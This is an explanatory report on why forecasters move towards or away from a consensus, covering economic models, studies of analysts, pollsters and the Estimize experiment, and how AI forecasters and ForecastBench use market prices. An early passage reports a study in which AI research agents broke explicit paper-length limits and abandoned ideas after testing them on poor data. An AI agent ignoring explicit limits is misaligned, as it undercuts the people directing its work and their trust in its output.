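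Whether that was a mistake depends on what the scores were for. The researchers' scale defined a 1 as a typical language-model idea and a 5 as one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher, which may have encouraged them to reward originality. Someone choosing which projects to fund might reasonably care more about importance, if the models' judgments of importance are sound, but TASTE can't show whether they are.

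In the recorded discussions, 17% of the researchers' disagreements arose mainly because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. An evaluator could resolve these by showing each side the relevant passage or paper, and could do the same when a model disagrees with the answer key. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that an experiment could test, such as how well a technique would generalise.

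Running the experiments would be the strongest test. An evaluator could randomly pick pairs of projects on which a model and the researchers disagree, fund both projects in each pair, and have the results judged by people who don't know who preferred which project. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) shows that something like this is possible for part of the research process. It gave models and human experts fixed research problems and scored them by how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This doesn't contradict the TASTE results, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem, and the original TASTE study didn't include Opus 5.5.

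Other benchmarks of research judgment depend on what people chose or approved. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores models' proposals by how closely they match what researchers published the following year. This measures what the field decided to work on rather than how well the ideas turned out, so an excellent idea that nobody tried gets no credit. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses conference reviewers' ratings of whether a method was sound and checks them against the papers, which should catch some of the reviewers' mistakes.

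Even without an outcome to check against, evaluators can look for faults that don't depend on taste. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which researchers who had written two unpublished papers reviewed AI agents' attempts to answer the same research questions and rejected both. The people who ran the study acknowledge that the reviewers might have preferred their own approach. But the agents had also broken explicit limits on paper length and dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data, and those faults support the rejections whatever the reviewers preferred.

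Experiments can't settle every disagreement, however. About 21% of the disagreements between the TASTE researchers arose because they weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently. A model and a researcher can agree on all the facts and prefer different projects without either being wrong, but the benchmark still marks the model as wrong.

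## Why do human forecasters move towards the consensus, or away from it?

Forecasters may move towards a consensus because they learn from it or because they gain from agreeing with it. In other circumstances, they gain from standing out. Economists have modelled each of these cases by specifying what a forecaster knows and what is rewarded, then working out which report earns the largest reward.

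### A penalty for departing from the consensus

In the simplest model, a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, knows that the consensus is c, and reports r. The forecaster loses (r − p)² for departing from their own belief, which is the extra Brier penalty they expect from misreporting. They also lose λ(r − c)² for departing from the consensus, where λ is the weight of this second loss relative to the first. The total loss is smallest when

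r = (p + λc)/(1 + λ).

If the forecaster believes 70%, the consensus is 40% and λ is 1, the best report is 55%. With λ = 0.25 it is 64%, and with λ = 3 it is 47.5%. People in reciprocal scoring face the same trade-off, except that they have to guess the other team's median.

A reader who knows λ and the consensus can undo the shading, since p = (1 + λ)r − λc. In the first case, p = 2 × 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.70. But readers rarely know λ, and it probably differs between forecasters.

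Shading also makes the consensus slow to react. Suppose some news raises everyone's belief from 40% to 70%, and they all shade towards the last published average with λ = 1. The next three averages are 55%, 62.5% and 66.25%. Opinion would seem to be shifting gradually, although everyone had changed their mind at once.

The formula also covers anti-herding, where a forecaster gains from being far from the consensus and λ is therefore negative. With λ = −0.2, a forecaster whose belief is 70% reports 77.5%. The formula does not explain why λ would be positive or negative.

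### Learning from the consensus is not herding

In this formula, p is what the forecaster believes after considering everything they know, including the consensus. Suppose a forecaster's own research points to 70%, but they learn that a well-informed group says 40% and settle on 50%. Reporting 50% is honest and probably sensible, while reporting 45% would be herding.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, give a standard model of the honest forecast. All forecasters start from the same public expectation, m, and each also has some private evidence, s. The honest forecast is

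(τs + νm)/(τ + ν),

where τ is the precision of the private evidence and ν is the precision of the public expectation. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so more reliable information gets more weight.) If everyone starts out expecting economic growth of 2%, and one forecaster has equally precise private evidence pointing to 4%, that forecaster should say 3%. They have moved halfway to the shared expectation without any reward for agreeing with anyone.

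Forecasts that cluster together are poor evidence of herding. Even honest forecasts vary less than outcomes do, because forecasters can't foresee everything that moves the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen complain that the popular press often mistakes this for herd behaviour. Devenow and Welch (1996) similarly point out that many investors may buy the same shares simply because they received the same information.

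Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) note in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that forecasters become more accurate when they adjust properly for other people's views, but less accurate when they mimic the consensus to seem well informed.

People can also herd without meaning to. If a forecaster and the consensus both rely on the same government report, the forecaster counts that report twice by moving closer to the consensus.

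### Information cascades

Even people who care only about being right, and who learn from each other correctly, can make the same mistake by copying one another. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how this happens in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

Suppose people take turns publicly predicting whether a regulator will approve a new drug. Approval and rejection seem equally likely at first. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and can see the earlier predictions but not the clues behind them.

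1. The first person's clue points to approval, so they put the chance at 70% and say yes.
2. The second person can tell what the first person's clue was. If their own clue also points to approval, the chance is 84% and they say yes. If it points to rejection, the two clues cancel out and they toss a coin. Suppose they say yes.
3. The third person's clue points to rejection. But the first clue pointed to approval and the second probably did too, which leaves the chance of approval at 57%, so they say yes. With a clue pointing to approval, they would have put the chance at 88% and also said yes.
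4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have said yes whatever their clue was. The fourth is therefore in the same position and says yes, as does everyone after them.

In an *information cascade*, people's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence. If each person in a long line has a clue that is right 70% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula gives about a 75% chance that the group settles on the right answer, which is only slightly better than one person acting on one clue. If 25 people had pooled their clues and gone with the majority, they would have been right 98% of the time.

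Nobody in this example is rewarded for agreeing. The third person isn't herding, since yes is the better guess. But people who answer later are worse off, because they can't learn the third person's useful clue from that answer. A unanimous vote of 100 people can therefore reflect the evidence of only the first two.

This example depends on the yes/no format. If the third person had announced a probability, it would have been 57% rather than 88%, and everyone could have told that their clue pointed to rejection. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research since then, compares this with a group whose members can see all the earlier evidence. That group eventually settles on the right answer.

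Cascades also break easily, since they rest on little evidence. Suppose a newspaper publishes an equally reliable clue pointing to rejection after the third prediction. A fourth person whose own clue also points to rejection then puts the chance of approval at 36% and predicts rejection.

The survey reports that patients waiting for a transplant have made the same kind of inference, refusing good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had turned them down.

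### Reputation: sharing the blame

A forecaster who wants to look competent may copy others even without learning anything from them. Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) models managers who decide in turn whether to invest and care only about their reputations. Able managers get useful information, while the others get noise, and none of them knows which kind they are. Employers see each manager's decision and later learn whether the investment was good.

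The model's main assumption is that skilled managers tend to see the same evidence, and so make the same mistakes. Two managers who agree are therefore more likely to be skilled than two who disagree.

For example, suppose half of all managers are able. The able ones all see the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and the others effectively toss a coin. Good and bad investments are equally common. If employers take both managers' decisions at face value, they estimate the chance that the second manager is able as follows.

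| Second manager's decision | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

The second manager's reputation starts at 50%. It barely falls if both managers make the same mistake, but a lone mistake ruins it. Being right also improves it less when the first manager was wrong, because employers know that an able colleague would probably have seen the same thing.

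If the second manager's evidence contradicts the first manager's decision, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and either decision has an even chance of being right. Acting on the contrary evidence gives the second manager an expected reputation of 33%, while copying gives 56%. Employers who realize the manager would copy anyway will ignore the second decision and leave the rating at 50%, but that is still better than 33%, so the manager copies.

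Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, reached a related result for stock analysts. In his model, analysts release earnings forecasts that are closer to prior expectations than their information justifies, and similar to those other analysts have already announced. Weaker analysts do this to pass for stronger ones, who earn more.

### Do able forecasters have to make the same mistakes?

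Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, showed that herding doesn't usually depend on able managers sharing errors. Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did, but shared errors are necessary in their model only because of an assumption that, in the symmetric case, amounts to good and bad investments being exactly equally likely beforehand.

Suppose instead that 60% of investments are good, and that able managers' errors are independent. The first manager invests, but the second manager's evidence points the other way. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the chance that the investment is good is still 60%. If employers assume the decision reflects the second manager's own evidence, that manager's expected reputation is about 48% from investing and 42% from declining, so the manager invests.

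That may be bad for the employer. If a good investment gains $1 million and a bad one loses $2 million, an investment with a 60% chance of success loses $200,000 on average. A manager who cared about the money would decline it, but this one invests because the employer judges managers by whether they predict correctly, and success is the more likely outcome.

Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in 2006 that reputation can pull a forecast towards the shared expectation even if there is only one forecaster. For example, a forecaster might have private evidence that points to 4% growth when everyone started from 2%, and so expect 3%. Clients will judge the forecaster's ability by how close the private evidence was to the outcome, and they work out that evidence from the forecast. An honest forecast of 3% would reveal the evidence of 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, and so wants clients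 to think the evidence pointed to 3%. An honest forecaster with that evidence would report 2.5%, so this forecaster does too.

Shading works only on clients who trust the forecast. Once they expect it, they correct for it, which gives the forecaster a reason to shade again. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, as a result, no precise forecast can be credible. In the simplest stable arrangement, the forecaster can credibly say only that growth will be "high" or "low". If growth usually varies by about one percentage point around 2%, those words amount to forecasts of 2.56% and 1.44%. These forecasts are no longer biased towards 2%, but their mean squared error is 36% higher than that of honest ones.

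In this model, clients can fix the problem by committing in advance to judge the forecaster by the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Honest forecasting is then the forecaster's best strategy again, because the problem came from clients trying to work out how good the forecaster's evidence was.

Judging experts by their actions rather than the results can make their decisions worse. The economist Andrea Prat shows that when employers can observe an expert's action directly, the expert has a reason to ignore useful private evidence and do what an able expert would be expected to do. Agreement scores seem open to the same objection.

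Concern for reputation can also push forecasters away from the consensus. Able forecasters have better evidence, so their honest forecasts differ more from what everyone expected. A bold forecast therefore looks like a sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasters who know their own ability well enough will tend to exaggerate, while those who don't will be cautious.

### Contests reward standing out

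Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and whoever gets the best Brier score on that one question wins the whole prize. If all ten report 70%, they tie, and each can expect a tenth of the prize. If one of them reports 71% instead, that person wins the whole prize whenever the event happens, so their expected share rises from 10% to 70%. Misreporting their belief worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

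The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule here, but the forecaster is now trying to score better than nine other people rather than get the best expected score.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's second model in the 2006 paper is a contest of this kind with a very large number of entrants, in which the forecast closest to the outcome wins. Most rivals' forecasts lie near the shared expectation, so a forecaster who wins with an unusual number shares the prize with fewer people. Moving slightly from the honest forecast, away from the shared expectation, barely reduces the chance of being right, because that chance is highest at the honest forecast and changes little close to it. The move also means sharing the prize with fewer rivals, so everyone puts too much weight on their private evidence.

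The growth example shows how the same forecaster would behave under different rewards. The last column compares the mean squared error of the forecasts under each reward with that of honest forecasts.

| What the forecaster wants | Weight on private evidence | Forecast | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be accurate | 0.50 | 3.0% | None |
| To look able to trusting clients | 0.25 | 2.5% | 25% |
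| To win a large contest | 0.62 | 3.24% | 6% |

With these numbers, the contest does much less damage than concern for reputation does. A reader who knows that the forecasters are in a contest can also work out their evidence from their forecasts, as with the shrinkage formula.

Contests can also distort forecasts by drawing an entrant towards a rival's answer. Someone who leads with one question left can be sure of staying ahead of the nearest rival by giving the same answer.

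### Why some forecasters gain more than others from standing out

In the contest above, forecasters make different predictions partly because they have different evidence. Laster and colleagues explain why forecasters might do so even with the same evidence and beliefs. In their model, an employer pays a forecaster for accuracy and for publicity, which goes to whoever predicts the outcome correctly and is shared if several people do.

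Suppose 100 economists agree on the chances for next year's growth: 40% for 2%, 20% each for 1% and 3%, and 10% each for 0% and 4%. They care only about publicity, which is split equally among those who forecast correctly. If they all forecast 2%, each has a 40% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity, for an expected share of 0.4%. An economist who switches to 4% has a 10% chance of getting all of it.

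People will keep switching until 40 of them forecast 2%, 20 each forecast 1% and 3%, and 10 each forecast 0% and 4%. Every forecast then has the same expected share, 1%. The spread of forecasts matches the spread of possible outcomes, so a newspaper reader would think the forecasters disagree, even though they all share the same view. The average forecast is still 2%, so the consensus can be sound even when many forecasters deliberately don't give their best estimate.

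If accuracy also affects pay, more of the economists stay near 2%. Laster and colleagues expected the balance to depend on the employer. A manufacturer uses forecasts to plan production and mostly wants them to be accurate. An independent consultant needs clients, and in the 1990s the winner of *Business Week*'s annual survey got a write-up with a photograph. The press had little reason to name the worst forecasters, because they might then have stopped taking part, so a bold forecast that failed did the forecaster little harm. In line with this, independent forecasters' growth forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for industrial companies.

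Laster and colleagues also mention a less flattering possibility, the "Rolodex hypothesis". Journalists who want a range of opinions may keep calling the same reliable optimist or pessimist, whether or not they are ever right. Such a forecaster doesn't need to win anything, and would be expected to err in the same direction year after year.

### Small details of the scoring rule

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined the scoring systems of forecasting websites and found some incentives to move towards the consensus and others to move away from it.

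Some sites scored people relative to the average Brier score of everyone else on the question. Under that rule, someone who knows nothing about the subject can gain by copying the average forecast. Suppose two other people forecast 20% and 60%, and a newcomer enters the average, 40%. If the event happens, the newcomer's Brier score is 0.36 and the others average 0.40. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.16 and 0.20. Lower scores are better, so the newcomer beats the others' average by 0.04 either way. Where the site adds up these gains, people have an incentive to copy the average on every question.

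For a newcomer with no other information, the average forecast is the best estimate, so copying it isn't herding. But these copies add no evidence to the consensus. Sempere and Lawsen point out that they also make it slower to change, because people who copy the average on many questions don't often update their forecasts. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that someone could reach the top 100 there within a few months just by copying the community median.

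Metaculus tournaments that awarded money only to the top few places gave forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities away from the consensus to improve their chances of finishing near the top.

### Which rewards predict herding?

Forecasters can be expected to herd, or move towards the consensus, when they are paid directly for closeness to it, can see or guess it, and disagree with it. They can also be expected to herd when their job is one where lone mistakes are punished more than shared ones, particularly if they are unsure of their own ability. They can be expected to anti-herd, or move away from the consensus, when there are prizes for finishing first, when being right while others are wrong brings publicity, or when they want to show off ability they are confident they have. A proper scoring rule applied to outcomes should cause neither, provided that forecasters care about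 their expected score and not their rank.

Most professionals face several of these rewards at once. A bank's economist might fear being the only one to miss a recession and also hope to be the only one to predict it. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine reputation, competition and bias in a single model, which researchers can fit to real forecasts to estimate how much each one matters. Without such data, knowing that a forecaster has a reputation to protect isn't enough to predict whether they will move towards the consensus or away from it.

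## How much herding has been found among human forecasters?

Clustered forecasts are easy to mistake for herding. Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, found that stock analysts agreed with each other five to ten times more than with the earnings companies later reported, and they attributed this to herding. But an unexpected event can produce the same pattern without herding. If 20 analysts honestly expect a company to earn $2.00 a share, give or take 2 cents, and a factory fire then cuts earnings to $1.80, their forecasts will be about ten times closer to each other than to the outcome.

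To detect herding, researchers need a test that works without seeing the evidence behind each forecast.

### The overshooting test

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, found a way to do this using only the forecasts, the consensus and the outcomes. An honest best estimate should be too high about as often as it is too low. That should be true whatever the forecaster knew at the time, including whether the estimate was above or below the consensus. The test has four steps:

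1. Compare each forecast with the consensus just before it came out, and separate the forecasts above the consensus from those below it.
2. Among the forecasts above the consensus, find the share that turned out higher than the outcome, ignoring any that were exactly right.
3. Among the forecasts below the consensus, find the share that turned out lower than the outcome.
4. Average the two shares. A result of 0.5 means no bias, a lower result means herding and a higher one means anti-herding.

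For example, suppose the consensus is $2.00 and an analyst's best estimate is $2.20, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cents. If the analyst reports $2.20, the forecast has a 50% chance of being too high. That chance falls to 31% if the analyst herds and reports $2.10, and rises to 69% if the analyst exaggerates and reports $2.30.

Averaging the two shares protects the test against surprises that affect everyone. In a year when an unexpected recession lowers earnings, perhaps 70% of the forecasts above the consensus are too high, but only 30% of those below it are too low, so the average is still 50%. Pooling all the forecasts could give the wrong answer. If 800 forecasts were above the consensus and 200 below, 620 of the 1,000 would have overshot in the direction they departed from the consensus, which would look like anti-herding.

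The test can't show why a forecast was biased. Someone who honestly overestimates the quality of their own evidence will go too far from the consensus, and so will someone who makes random mistakes. If a forecaster's best estimate equals the consensus but they carelessly report 10 cents more, the forecast is counted as above the consensus and will probably turn out too high. Conversely, forecasters who stay too close to last year's figure can look as if they are herding.

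### Stock analysts

*Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) reports that Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to US analysts' earnings forecasts from 1989 to 2001 and found strong anti-herding. The German study got a similar result for 1994–2005, with about 60% of forecasts overshooting the outcome in the direction away from the consensus. If errors follow a bell curve and all analysts exaggerate by the same amount, 60% corresponds to an exaggeration of about a quarter of the errors' standard deviation, or 5 cents in the example above.

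The exaggeration was stronger for companies that more analysts followed, which fits the theory that contests reward standing out. It was much weaker in years when a company lost money. Analysts who covered many companies or industries were more inclined to herd, perhaps because they had less time to research each one. Naujoks and colleagues also found anti-herding in dot-com bubble forecasts for the Neuer Markt, Germany's stock market for young technology companies, even though many people had blamed analysts there for following each other.

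The evidence for herding is stronger for analysts' recommendations to buy or sell a stock. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer. They conclude that investors know analysts tend to herd, and so treat a departure as more informative. This evidence is less direct than the overshooting test, since a departure from the consensus might contain more news even if every analyst were honest. But analysts may have more reason to worry about how a recommendation looks beside everyone else's, because no single outcome proves it right or wrong in the way that reported earnings do for an earnings forecast.

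### Economists and currency forecasters

Clements (2015), in *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?*, applied the overshooting test to forecasts of annual growth and inflation. Forecasters tended to exaggerate their differences from the consensus, except at the shortest horizon, when they tended to herd. A plausible explanation, which the test can't confirm, is that much of the year's data is available by then, so a forecaster who is far from everyone else risks an embarrassing mistake.

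In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Owen Lamont found that as economists became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. This fits the idea that a secure reputation makes it safer to stand out, but it could also mean that forecasters become overconfident with age.

Even people with little apparent reason to show off seem to exaggerate their differences from the consensus. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* used an Israeli survey of companies' inflation forecasts. The organizers controlled what each company learned about the consensus, which removes much of the usual doubt about what forecasters had seen. The companies anti-herded significantly, but less so as inflation fell. Bold survey answers presumably don't win a company clients, so overreaction seems a better explanation here than a desire for publicity.

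The amount of herding found can depend on the test used. Allayioti and Garratt studied forecasts for nine currencies up to December 2024 in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, with an average of about 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. When they tested whether people revised their forecasts towards the current consensus, 86% of cases suggested herding. The figure fell to 44% when they used an earlier consensus. This is probably because the current consensus already includes everyone's reaction to the latest news, so people who respond to the same news appear to be following each other.

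A test based on forecast errors found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases. In the rest, it found anti-herding more often than herding. Forecasters also revised their forecasts too far. This overreaction was statistically significant for only one of the nine currencies at one month ahead, but for all nine at six months. Allayioti and Garratt think most of the differences between forecasters come from different views, noise and individual error. They found little sign that economic or political uncertainty made forecasters herd more.

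Paul Hubert's *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?* (2015) found that central banks' inflation forecasts influenced private ones in all five countries studied: Sweden, the UK, Canada, Switzerland and Japan. This isn't necessarily herding, since a central bank's forecast can reveal what it plans to do with interest rates, which affect inflation.

### Does a bold forecast endanger an analyst's job?

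Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, tested whether employers punish analysts for departing from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them for bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus, even when accuracy was held constant. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as would be expected if they understood this risk.

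Marcelino's master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (2015), repeated the analysis with US data from 1983 to 2013. On average, 10.6% of analysts left the database each year. The least accurate 5% were about 1.7 percentage points more likely to leave than the others. Bold analysts were also more likely to leave than less bold analysts with the same accuracy, but Marcelino calls this tendency slight, and it weakened after 2003, when new rules on analysts' conflicts of interest took effect. The thesis counts anyone who stopped submitting forecasts as having lost their job, though some may have left for a better one.

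An analyst's career prospects also depend on whether their forecasts are above or below the consensus. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious firm. But analysts who often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to make such a move, after controlling for accuracy, and 38% less likely to move to a less prestigious firm.

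Brokerage firms probably valued optimistic analysts because they helped sell shares and win investment-banking business. An analyst could therefore gain by forecasting above the consensus and lose by forecasting below it. A study that measures only the distance from the consensus would combine these opposite effects.

In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) called a forecast bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. They counted all other forecasts as herding. Bold forecasts were more accurate, so employers who discourage them may be losing useful information. Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger firm.

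An honest analyst could make either kind of forecast under this definition. Suppose the consensus is $2.00 and an analyst's forecast is $2.10. If the analyst finds strong sales and raises the forecast to $2.30, it is bold. If the analyst finds weak sales and lowers it to $2.05, it counts as herding. The accuracy of bold forecasts may therefore come from the evidence that prompted them, in which case making a forecast bolder without such evidence wouldn't improve it.

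Bold forecasts can also be more accurate even if analysts exaggerate. If the consensus is $2.00 and the evidence supports $2.20, a forecast of $2.30 is too high but still closer to $2.20 than the consensus is.

### What happened when a website hid other people's forecasts

The best evidence on how seeing a consensus affects forecasts comes from Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined 38,115 forecasts from 2012 to 2015. Website records showed whether each user had viewed the page of other users' forecasts before making their own.

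Users who look at other users' forecasts may differ from those who don't, so in 2015 the researchers ran an experiment with Estimize. For randomly chosen stocks, they hid these forecasts from randomly chosen users, who could still see the consensus of Wall Street analysts. They matched each of these "blind" forecasts with one made within 24 hours by a user who could see both. This gave them 103 earnings announcements with at least 15 pairs of forecasts each. After making a blind forecast, users could see the hidden forecasts and revise their own.

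| Comparison | Individual forecasts | Average of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Users who chose to look or not, 2012–15 | More accurate among those who looked | More accurate among those who didn't look in 59% of announcements |
| Randomly blinded users and matched users | More accurate among those who could see, by about 0.2 cents | More accurate among blind users in 62 of 103 announcements |
| The same users before and after seeing | More accurate after seeing in 10 of 13 announcements | More accurate before seeing in 10 of 13 announcements, with one tie |

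Seeing other people's forecasts made individuals more accurate but usually made their average less accurate. Da and Huang explain this with an identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their mean. If individual errors shrink but diversity shrinks by more, the average gets worse.

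Suppose one forecaster is 6 cents too high and another, working alone, would be 4 cents too low. Their average would be 1 cent too high. If the second forecaster instead sees the first forecast and moves halfway towards it, the second forecast ends up 1 cent too high. The average squared error of the individuals falls from 26 to 18.5, but diversity falls from 25 to 6.25. The average forecast is now 3.5 cents too high, because the first forecaster's mistake has affected both forecasts.

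If both people had equally good evidence, the second would be right to move halfway. A consensus can therefore get worse even when everyone learns from it sensibly.

Da and Huang's estimates suggest that most users were still anti-herding or overconfident, although the two researchers describe the effect as herding. They compared each forecast's error with its distance from the consensus. The slope of this relationship is 1 − h/k, where k is the weight users gave their private evidence and h is the weight that would have been most accurate. The slope was 0.424 for users who hadn't looked at the other forecasts, which means they gave their own evidence about 74% too much weight. It was 0.150 for those who had looked, which means they gave it about 18% too much. On average, looking moved users closer to the honest forecast but not past it.

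Some users strongly influenced the rest. The researchers identified the users whose forecasts were viewed most often, directly or through other popular users. When these users' forecasts differed from the consensus, the final consensus tended to move in their direction, yet their forecasts were no more accurate than other people's.

The advantage of hiding forecasts is less certain than the number of wins suggests. If blind and sighted groups were equally good, the blind group would win at least 62 of 103 comparisons about 2% of the time, so the main experiment is fairly good evidence. But in the 13 announcements where the same people revised their forecasts, the average absolute error was about 22.9 cents before and after they saw the other forecasts. The blind forecasts were closer in ten cases, mostly by less than half a cent, and one large loss, on the drug company Gilead, cancelled out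 those gains.

Estimize was convinced and began hiding other users' forecasts from everyone in November 2015. Its consensus had beaten Wall Street's 57% of the time before the change, and beat it 64% of the time for the same stocks over the following year. This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment, so other changes may have contributed. The improvement was smaller, and not statistically clear, for stocks with more than 30 forecasts.

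### Pollsters in the 2015 British election

Opinion polls allow a different check, because sampling error sets a rough minimum for how much honest polls should differ. If two parties each have about a third of the vote, a random sample of 2,000 people gives a lead with a standard deviation of

√(0.67/2,000) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

Before the 2015 British general election, the final polls ranged from a two-point Labour lead to a one-point Conservative lead. That is a spread of three points, whereas nine such polls would typically spread across about five. The Conservatives won by more than six points.

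An inquiry led by the statistician Patrick Sturgis concluded in 2016 that polls before the 2015 British general election had been wrong mainly because their samples were unrepresentative. It also found that the polls differed from each other less than their sample sizes implied, and it couldn't rule out herding. The narrow spread doesn't prove herding, because pollsters can legitimately reduce the variation by adjusting their samples to match how people voted at the previous election.

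There is better evidence for one company, Survation. On the eve of the election, it ran a telephone poll that put the Conservatives six points ahead, almost exactly the final margin. Its chief executive, Damian Lyons Lowe, later admitted that he "chickened out" of publishing the poll because it was so far from the others. A score based on agreement with the other polls would have ranked it last.

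### Why the results differ

Studies using the overshooting test have found anti-herding more often than herding among stock analysts, economists and currency forecasters. The signs of herding come mostly from stock recommendations, very short-range economic forecasts, inexperienced analysts and polls.

Different rewards may explain part of this. An analyst who makes hundreds of earnings forecasts can survive many mistakes made alone, and one impressive success may attract clients. A pollster's final poll is judged once, very publicly, alongside every competitor's. A young analyst has less of a record to fall back on after a mistake. But Naujoks and colleagues found no link between German analysts' experience and herding, which doesn't fit this explanation. The groups also differ in other ways, such as what they forecast and how much they know.

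The effect of visibility is clearer because Estimize randomly varied whether users could see each other's forecasts. Forecasts were about 11% less spread out when users could see the others than when they could not. For a small number of announcements with fewer than 15 contributors, however, visible forecasts could be more spread out than blind ones. Da and Huang suggest that users may deliberately try to stand out when they have few rivals.

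The frequent findings of anti-herding don't show that agreement scores are harmless. The professionals in these studies had mixed incentives, but none had a contract that paid them directly for matching the consensus. Forecasters in the COVID-19 policy tournament did have such an incentive, and some admitted that it affected their answers.

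## What do AI forecasters do when they are shown the market price?

When language models are given a market's price, many of them forecast something very close to it, and those that depart from it are usually less accurate than the price. The best evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasting benchmark. The institute tests some models on the same questions with and without the price, then scores their forecasts against what happened.

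### Market questions and dataset questions

Every two weeks, the institute publishes 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates by filling in templates with public data. One from September 2025 asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. Systems forecast each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

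The other half are *market questions*, which come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. An example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Some of these sites, including Metaculus, combine people's forecasts instead of running a market, so "price" here means either a market price or a combined forecast.

The institute draws up the questions ten days before forecasts are due and records the price of each market question that day. AI teams receive the questions on the final day, when the recorded price is ten days old.

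### Who sees the price?

In the original ForecastBench paper, Karger and colleagues tested models with and without the market price, and the most accurate ones all had it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score on market questions improved from 0.133 without the price to 0.107 with it, while its score on dataset questions was 0.138 both times.

Since October 2025 the institute has kept two leaderboards. Models on the Baseline leaderboard get no market prices or tools. On the Tournament leaderboard, the institute includes the market price in the prompts for its own runs. Outside teams can give their models any information they choose, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. A system with web access can therefore look up the current price.

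The superforecasters also had the market price. Dominus found the price in the data for all 90 market questions in their set, and one superforecaster described a market price of 36% as about right in their notes.

### Does ForecastBench still score agreement?

ForecastBench originally gave forecasts on unsettled market questions a provisional score, using the previous day's crowd forecast as the reference. Karger and colleagues justified this by noting that crowd forecasts tend to move towards the truth as the deadline approaches. This is a good argument when a question settles next week, but it is weak when the deadline is distant, as with a question about a landing on Mars by 2030.

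These provisional scores were also on a different scale from the final ones. If the crowd gives an event a 30% chance and never changes its forecast, a system that copies the crowd gets a penalty of zero every night until the question settles. It then gets 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, which averages 0.21 if 30% was the correct probability. Systems that stayed close to the crowd would therefore have looked better when more of their questions were still open.

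Karger and colleagues still described this design in slides from April 2025, but it no longer seems to apply. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had settled, and Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score of 75.6 from those 57 alone. If provisional scores for the remaining questions still counted, his result probably wouldn't match the published score.

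### How the market's own error enters the score

The price still affects the score, but as a measure of how hard each question was. Forecasters join at different times and answer different questions, so plain Brier scores would favour whoever got the easy ones. On the Tournament leaderboard, the institute corrects for this by subtracting the market's squared error, using the price on the day forecasts are due:

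adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)².

Lower scores are better, and a negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. Suppose the market price implies an 80% chance and a system forecasts 90%. The system scores 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 if the event happens and 0.81 − 0.64 = +0.17 if it doesn't. Its expected score is −0.01 if the true chance is 90%, and +0.01 if the true chance is 80%. Correctly disagreeing with the market now improves the system's expected score, whereas the old provisional method would have penalized the system 0.01 in both cases.

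A forecaster who submits the market's price scores zero. The adjustment doesn't create an incentive to do this, because the forecaster's report can't change the market's error.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well different forecasters did on them. It uses the same method for market questions on the Baseline leaderboard.

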